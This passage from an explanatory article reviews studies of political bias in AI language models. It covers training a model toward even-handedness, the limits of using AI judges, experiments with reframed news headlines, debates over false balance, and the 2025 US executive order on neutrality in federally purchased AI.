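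One of those wordings also appeared in the training prompts, which could have given Qwen an advantage. But Qwen also improved on other tests. On Anthropic's pairs, whose wording is quite different, its even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%. In the same comparison, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90% and Grok 4.3 scored 53%. Anthropic's own figure for Opus 4.7 was 95%, so a difference of a few points between models may reflect only the testing procedure.

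The training also affected choices it had not targeted. In one test, Qwen chose between outcomes involving different numbers of people from different groups, and the researchers calculated how many lives in one group it treated as equal to one life in another. Before training, the value it placed on other racial groups differed from the value it placed on white people by an average factor of about 38, which fell to about 3 afterwards. The improvement was much smaller for 64 public figures, some of whom the model still valued very little.

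Qwen's own policy preferences moved toward the centre but remained on the left. On an axis from Democratic to Republican politicians, where Joe Biden scores −9.4 and Donald Trump +9.7, its score went from −8.1 to −5.0. A model can therefore treat two sides more alike in what it writes for users and still prefer one side's policies.

### AI judges and matched subjects

GPT-5.5 assigned all the main scores, so Phan and colleagues repeated the scoring with Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models as judges. The trained Qwen had the best average with every judge, although its tone score varied from 45.2% to 61.5%. This is good evidence that the training reduced the kind of bias that language models can recognise.

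The paper is weaker evidence about which leading model is fairest. It reports that the ranking stayed the same with every judge, but the order of the other models changed. As judges, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each ranked itself first among the six leading models that all four judges scored. Gemini ranked GPT-5.5 fourth, and Claude ranked itself last.

The training has a similar weakness, because Gemini's sample answers defined what counted as balanced. If its right-wing samples were more extreme than its left-wing ones, the midpoint between them would lie to the right. The researchers used another AI judge to check samples from four models. They found that GPT-5.5 would have been a poor choice, because more than half of its left and right versions were hard to tell apart. They have not yet tried samples written and labelled by people.

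Choosing the pairs also takes political judgement. Obama and Reagan are both former two-term presidents, but other pairs are harder to defend. "Systemic racism" is paired with "rugged individualism", although the first names an injustice and the second an ideal many people admire. A model would lose points for readily explaining what is good about rugged individualism but hesitating to do the same for systemic racism, though few people on either side would want it to behave otherwise. Empathy on the left is paired with logic on the right, and the grocery chain Whole Foods with the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. These pairs reflect American stereotypes of the two sides more than political disputes.

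A left-right scale also fits some countries badly. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) compared ruling and opposition parties instead. They collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries, translated them into English where necessary, and tested whether nine models supported or opposed each one. Most of the models tended to support posts from Ukrainian politicians and oppose those from Russia's ruling party. With this method, researchers don't have to decide who counts as left-wing in Kenya or Pakistan, but they still rely on an AI judge. Human checkers agreed with the judge on 31 of 35 replies to posts and 28 of 35 comments on quoted posts.

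### Whether readers notice

None of these tests measured readers' opinions. A model that scores 61.5% for tone instead of 20.9% may influence people less, but nobody has shown this. AI judges may also react to changes that human readers ignore, and two experiments on news headlines give a reason to take that possibility seriously.

In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) used ten opinion headlines with short descriptions from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. They chose the ones that conservatives had trusted least in a preliminary test. In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotionally charged words with milder ones without changing the argument. In the headline "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", for example, it changed "attack" to "criticism" and "license" to "permission".

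Each of the 176 Republican participants saw some original headlines and some softened ones. Softening raised their trust by only 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% range of −0.07 to 0.17. It also had no detectable effect on whether they thought the headline told the whole story, would consider its perspective or saw it as biased against conservatives. A separate group saw both versions side by side, which ordinary readers don't, and rated the softened ones as slightly less biased, at 59.4 instead of 63.1 out of 100.

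In the second experiment, o3-mini could rephrase whole sentences and had instructions to lower the emotional intensity and match "a conservative communication style". It changed the civil rights headline to state that observers viewed Trump's executive order as permitting discrimination, without naming the observers. Among 176 conservatives, trust rose by 0.37 points (range 0.26 to 0.48), and perceived bias fell by 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 6. They also found the reframed headlines more complete. The 172 liberals did not object to the new versions and also trusted them slightly more, by 0.16 points.

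The two experiments had different participants and took place three months apart, but the ranges for trust differ so much that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The framing of the issue evidently mattered more to these readers than individual words did.

It is less clear that the reframed headlines were fairer. The model was told to write for conservatives, so its instructions slanted the text toward them. When other conservatives compared the two versions, they said the factual claims had changed in 38.1% of cases, compared with 24.0% for the softened headlines. Citing unnamed observers is also one of the 38 techniques that Phan and colleagues use to detect bias, so a text can seem fairer to readers while using a technique that an AI judge would count against it. The experiments also measured trust in a headline and willingness to consider it, not whether people changed their minds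 about civil rights law.

Feroz and Kunst also had six AI models simulate the participants, using each person's age, gender, race and survey answers. In the first experiment, all six models' answers suggested that softening the words had worked. In the main comparison, ratings of bias fell by 0.44 points among simulated readers but by only 0.09 among real readers, a drop that could easily have been chance. In the second experiment, three models wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly. Developers who rely on AI judges could therefore spend their effort on wording changes that readers never notice.

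Another approach is to have people rate a model's answers. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans compare 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Participants, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and participants perceived less slant. Republicans also became somewhat more interested in using the models.

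Partisans often see balanced coverage as hostile to their side, which could have explained the result if only Republicans had perceived a left lean. The agreement across parties makes that explanation less likely. Still, the ratings measure perceived slant, and an accurate answer can seem slanted to people who hold a common misconception. Like the news experiments, the study did not test whether answers that seemed more neutral influenced opinions less.

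### Whether equal treatment is neutral

The paired tests assume that a fair model treats both sides alike. Phan and colleagues defend this assumption by defining bias as inconsistency. In their analogy, someone who hates cats is not biased against cats if they hate all animals equally. By this definition, a model can be harsh about socialism without being biased, as long as it applies the same standards to capitalism. The main advantage is that testers don't have to decide which side is right. Anthropic adds the moral argument that a model does not respect the user's independence if it argues more persuasively for one side.

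Critics reply that equal treatment creates false balance when the evidence is lopsided. If one person asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and another asks for evidence that they do not, an honest answer to the second would be far more confident. A judge looking for unequal scepticism could mark the model down for this difference, even though the evidence justifies it. The results for Russia and Ukraine raise a similar question about values. A strict standard of equal treatment would count support for Ukraine's politicians over Russia's as bias, while someone who condemns the invasion might see the lack of that preference as a moral failing.

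Supporters of equal treatment partly accept this. False balance is on Phan's list of 38 techniques, and the paper says the training should leave consensus positions intact. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Both exceptions require a person, or the judge model in an automated test, to decide where consensus exists, and the two sides often disagree about that.

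Others think neutrality is unattainable but still worth approaching, including Jillian Fisher and colleagues, who ran the experiment with biased chatbots and a mayor's budget. Because no text can avoid framing, their paper *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025) proposes partial substitutes, such as presenting a range of reasonable views, being open about a slant, or making sure that users can choose among models with different leanings. The Washington Post's test suggests that this choice is still narrow, since even chatbots marketed to conservatives leaned left more often than right.

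Phan and colleagues also concede that the midpoint between two parties may not be what most people want. They suggest that developers could aim instead for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group of citizens that studies an issue and then recommends a policy. But a company with users worldwide would have to decide which country's citizens to choose.

How much these disagreements matter depends on what a test measures. When two people request the same kind of help with equally legitimate views, helping only one is hard to defend under any of these standards. Differences in tone are easier to justify if the subjects really differ, and accuracy may require differences in confidence. A test would avoid much of the argument if it required equal treatment in disputes about values and accuracy in disputes about facts.

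### A government's definition of bias

In the United States, this argument now affects which AI products the government can buy. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user requests or can readily see them. The order also calls for contracts that make a company pay to remove its model if an agency cancels because the company broke these rules.

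In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on the information agencies should obtain from sellers. It gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, so new contracts should now include the requirements. The requirements do not apply to consumer chatbots, but a company may prefer to adjust one model for all its customers rather than maintain a separate one for the government. Companies also face political pressure in other ways. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic publicised its work on even-handedness as the administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI".

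The main objection is that the rules let a government define bias, and a later administration could define it differently. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and lists related ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias, but no comparable ideas from the right. A company that wants federal contracts therefore has a reason to make its model more sceptical of the listed ideas than of their conservative counterparts, which a paired test would count as bias.

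In the order's defence, any buyer may set requirements for what it buys, and sellers can meet some of these by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results instead of changing their models' answers. Published tests would at least let outsiders see what a company means by "neutral". But the ban on partisan judgements covers only those that a developer builds in intentionally. A slant picked up unintentionally from training text would not break that rule, although an agency could still argue that the model is not a neutral tool.
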